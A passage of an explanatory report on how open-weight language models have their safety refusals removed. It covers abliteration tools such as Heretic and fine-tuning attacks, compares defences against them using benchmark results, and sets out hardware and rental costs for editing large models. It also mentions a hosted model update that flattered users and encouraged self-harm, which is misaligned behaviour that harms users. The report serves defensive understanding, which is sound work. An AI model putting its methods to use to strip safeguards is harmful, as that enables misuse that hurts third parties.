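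Muhamed and colleagues tested the defence on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The standard edit, applied while the model ran, made the undefended model comply with 85 percent of harmful requests, compared with 1.8 percent when the decoy was in place. They also ran Heretic, which tried 200 versions of the model, and the defence reduced the success rate of the most successful version from 88.7 percent to 18 percent. Across six families of defended models, the standard edit succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. One run of the defence took about two minutes on a single data-centre card, compared with 1 to 15 hours for defences that retrain the model.

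Two of the retrained models limited the standard edit to success rates of 4.4 and 6.8 percent, but Heretic succeeded against them 85.3 and 82.3 percent of the time, almost as often as against the undefended model. Another retrained model held Heretic to 1.3 percent, a better result than the decoy's. A defence can therefore stop the standard version of an attack and do almost nothing against the program that most people would use.

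Muhamed and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the decoy and adapts to it. In the worst case, that attacker succeeded 65 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the best of the retrained models. On the scale of expertise used so far, the decoy stops most tool users but only slows a practitioner. The researchers excluded attackers who fine-tune, and they assumed that the attacker has no copy of the model from before the defence was added. A developer therefore gains very little by adding a decoy to a model that is already on the internet.

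Some defences of this sort work less well. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) disguised the refusal signal by replacing it with random stand-ins and adjusting the rest of the model to work with them. This raised the refusal score after abliteration by only 2.16 points on one model. On another, the score rose by 14.70 points, but the model lost more of its general usefulness.

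### How the defences did in other hands

People who invent a defence choose the models, attacks and measure of success used to test it, so tests by others are stronger evidence. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, ran the largest comparison so far. They retrained six published defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and subjected each to five attacks, including Heretic. The six included Truong's disguise but not the longer refusals or the decoys.

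On a score that combined harmful compliance with the quality of ordinary answers, each of the six defences did worse than no defence on at least one model. Some defences looked safe only because they had broken the model. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Truong's defence cut harmful answers almost to zero, but only 17 percent of the model's replies addressed the question. Another defence nearly eliminated harmful answers from the smallest Llama model, but the model also refused 86 percent of harmless requests that sounded risky. These two defences would have ranked at the top of a test that counted only harmful answers.

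Brugere and colleagues tested the six defences on each defence's published settings. Most improved when the researchers searched for better settings, so the comparison somewhat understates how well they can work. The result for one defence agrees with the decoy study, where Heretic beat it 85.3 percent of the time. Here it did no better against Heretic than the undefended model, although the two groups used different models.

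Brugere and colleagues also proposed a defence. They trained each model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction that abliteration relies on, while preserving its previous answers and refusals. Averaging then yields little difference to subtract. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this cut the harm score after an attack with Heretic from 0.85 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the defence ranked first on average across the eight models. But they were testing their own defence, and the requests in their attacks largely overlapped with those used in training. They acknowledge that the defence makes attacks harder but still possible.

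### Training a model to resist training

Fine-tuning is harder to defend against because the attacker can change every weight. In one approach, developers simulate an attacker during training. They fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful examples, check which safeguards weaken, and adjust the original so that the same attack would be less effective, repeating the process many times.

Developers of such defences have often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. When other researchers attacked the models, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

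In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test to settle such differences. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. Five of these were versions of Llama 3 with published defences, tested using the files the defences' inventors had released. For each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, much as a patient expert would. The researchers then kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than a tenth of the original model's score on a general knowledge test.

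At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models, including the five with defences, and every model's worst-case harm score was above 0.74 out of 1. None of the five defences reliably kept the refusals in place. The score measures whether an answer complies and whether it is specific and convincing, not whether it is correct. The models in this part of the test had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

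Defences against fine-tuning don't reliably stop abliteration either. Young cites a study of such defences on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, in which abliteration still succeeded 79 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent without any defence.

### How long a defence lasts

Most of these defences raise the skill needed to remove refusals only until the tools are updated to defeat them. Working out how to defeat a new defence may take a researcher weeks, but once the method is built into a tool, anyone who installs the update can remove refusals with no more skill than before.

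The decoy defence that Muhamed and colleagues published in September 2026 may be less effective against Heretic 2.0, released in early November. They tested it against edits that look for a refusal direction, but according to Young, Heretic's new default method no longer uses directions. Young warns that defences built around finding a direction may therefore lose value. The new method still compares harmful requests with harmless ones, so a decoy might interfere with it too, but no test of that seems to exist. Weidmann wrote the new method to handle newer models rather than to defeat decoys.

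A developer can't update or withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can publish a better-defended model, but the old copies still work, and so do the tools made for them.

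The defender has to guess, before release, what attackers will try over the whole life of the model. Because people share edited models, the defence also has to hold against the most skilled person willing to publish one, so the average user's skill matters little.

A defence that takes two minutes of computing can be worth having even if it lasts only a few months. For hacking, those months may be the ones that matter, because software companies can use them to repair the flaws that a new model is good at finding. The delay helps less in biology, because a model that could help somebody make a pathogen in 2026 could still help them in 2030, when the defence would probably be long gone.

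Filtering training data holds up better over time than the other defences. A tool update can give every user a better method of editing models, but to supply knowledge that a model never learned, it would have to include a large body of expert text and the results of training on it.

### Memory, and renting it

The last obstacle, which has little to do with safety, is having a machine with enough memory to run the model. The table below assumes half a byte per parameter for a heavily compressed model, the usual two bytes for an uncompressed one, and about twelve bytes for training every weight. The training figure is based on the 780 GB given earlier for 65 billion parameters.

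| Model | Run, heavily compressed | Run at the usual two bytes | Train every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.9 billion parameters (the smaller gpt-oss) | 10 GB | 42 GB | 250 GB |
| 70 billion (the largest Llama 3) | 35 GB | 140 GB | 840 GB |
| 3 trillion (the class of Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1.5 TB | 6 TB | 36 TB |

These are minimums, because a running model also needs working space. A good gaming computer has perhaps 24 GB of graphics memory. It can hold the first model with compression, but it would need to use slower memory as well to hold the second. The third would require more than sixty such graphics cards. Downloading 6 TB over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take five and a half days.

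Abliteration and LoRA need far less memory than full training, so people can now remove safeguards from small and medium models at home. The largest models still need more memory than an ordinary user's machine has, even if the software would work on them.

Renting graphics cards weakens this limit considerably. Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3, described earlier, works out at about $2 per card per hour. At that price, the 19 data-centre cards of 80 GB needed to hold a compressed 3-trillion-parameter model would cost about $38 an hour, and the 75 needed for the uncompressed version about $150. Those sums are large for a hobbyist but small for a business or a criminal group that expects to earn the money back. At the same rate, the 17-hour training runs on filtered models would cost less than $70 each.

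People who rent machines still have to set them up. Spreading one model over dozens of cards takes a practitioner's skill, and the packaged programs' published tests cover only much smaller models. Renting also leaves a payment record, unlike using one's own computer. The hosted services described earlier already handle all of this for end users, so the memory limit now mostly affects people who want to make their own edit of a very large model.
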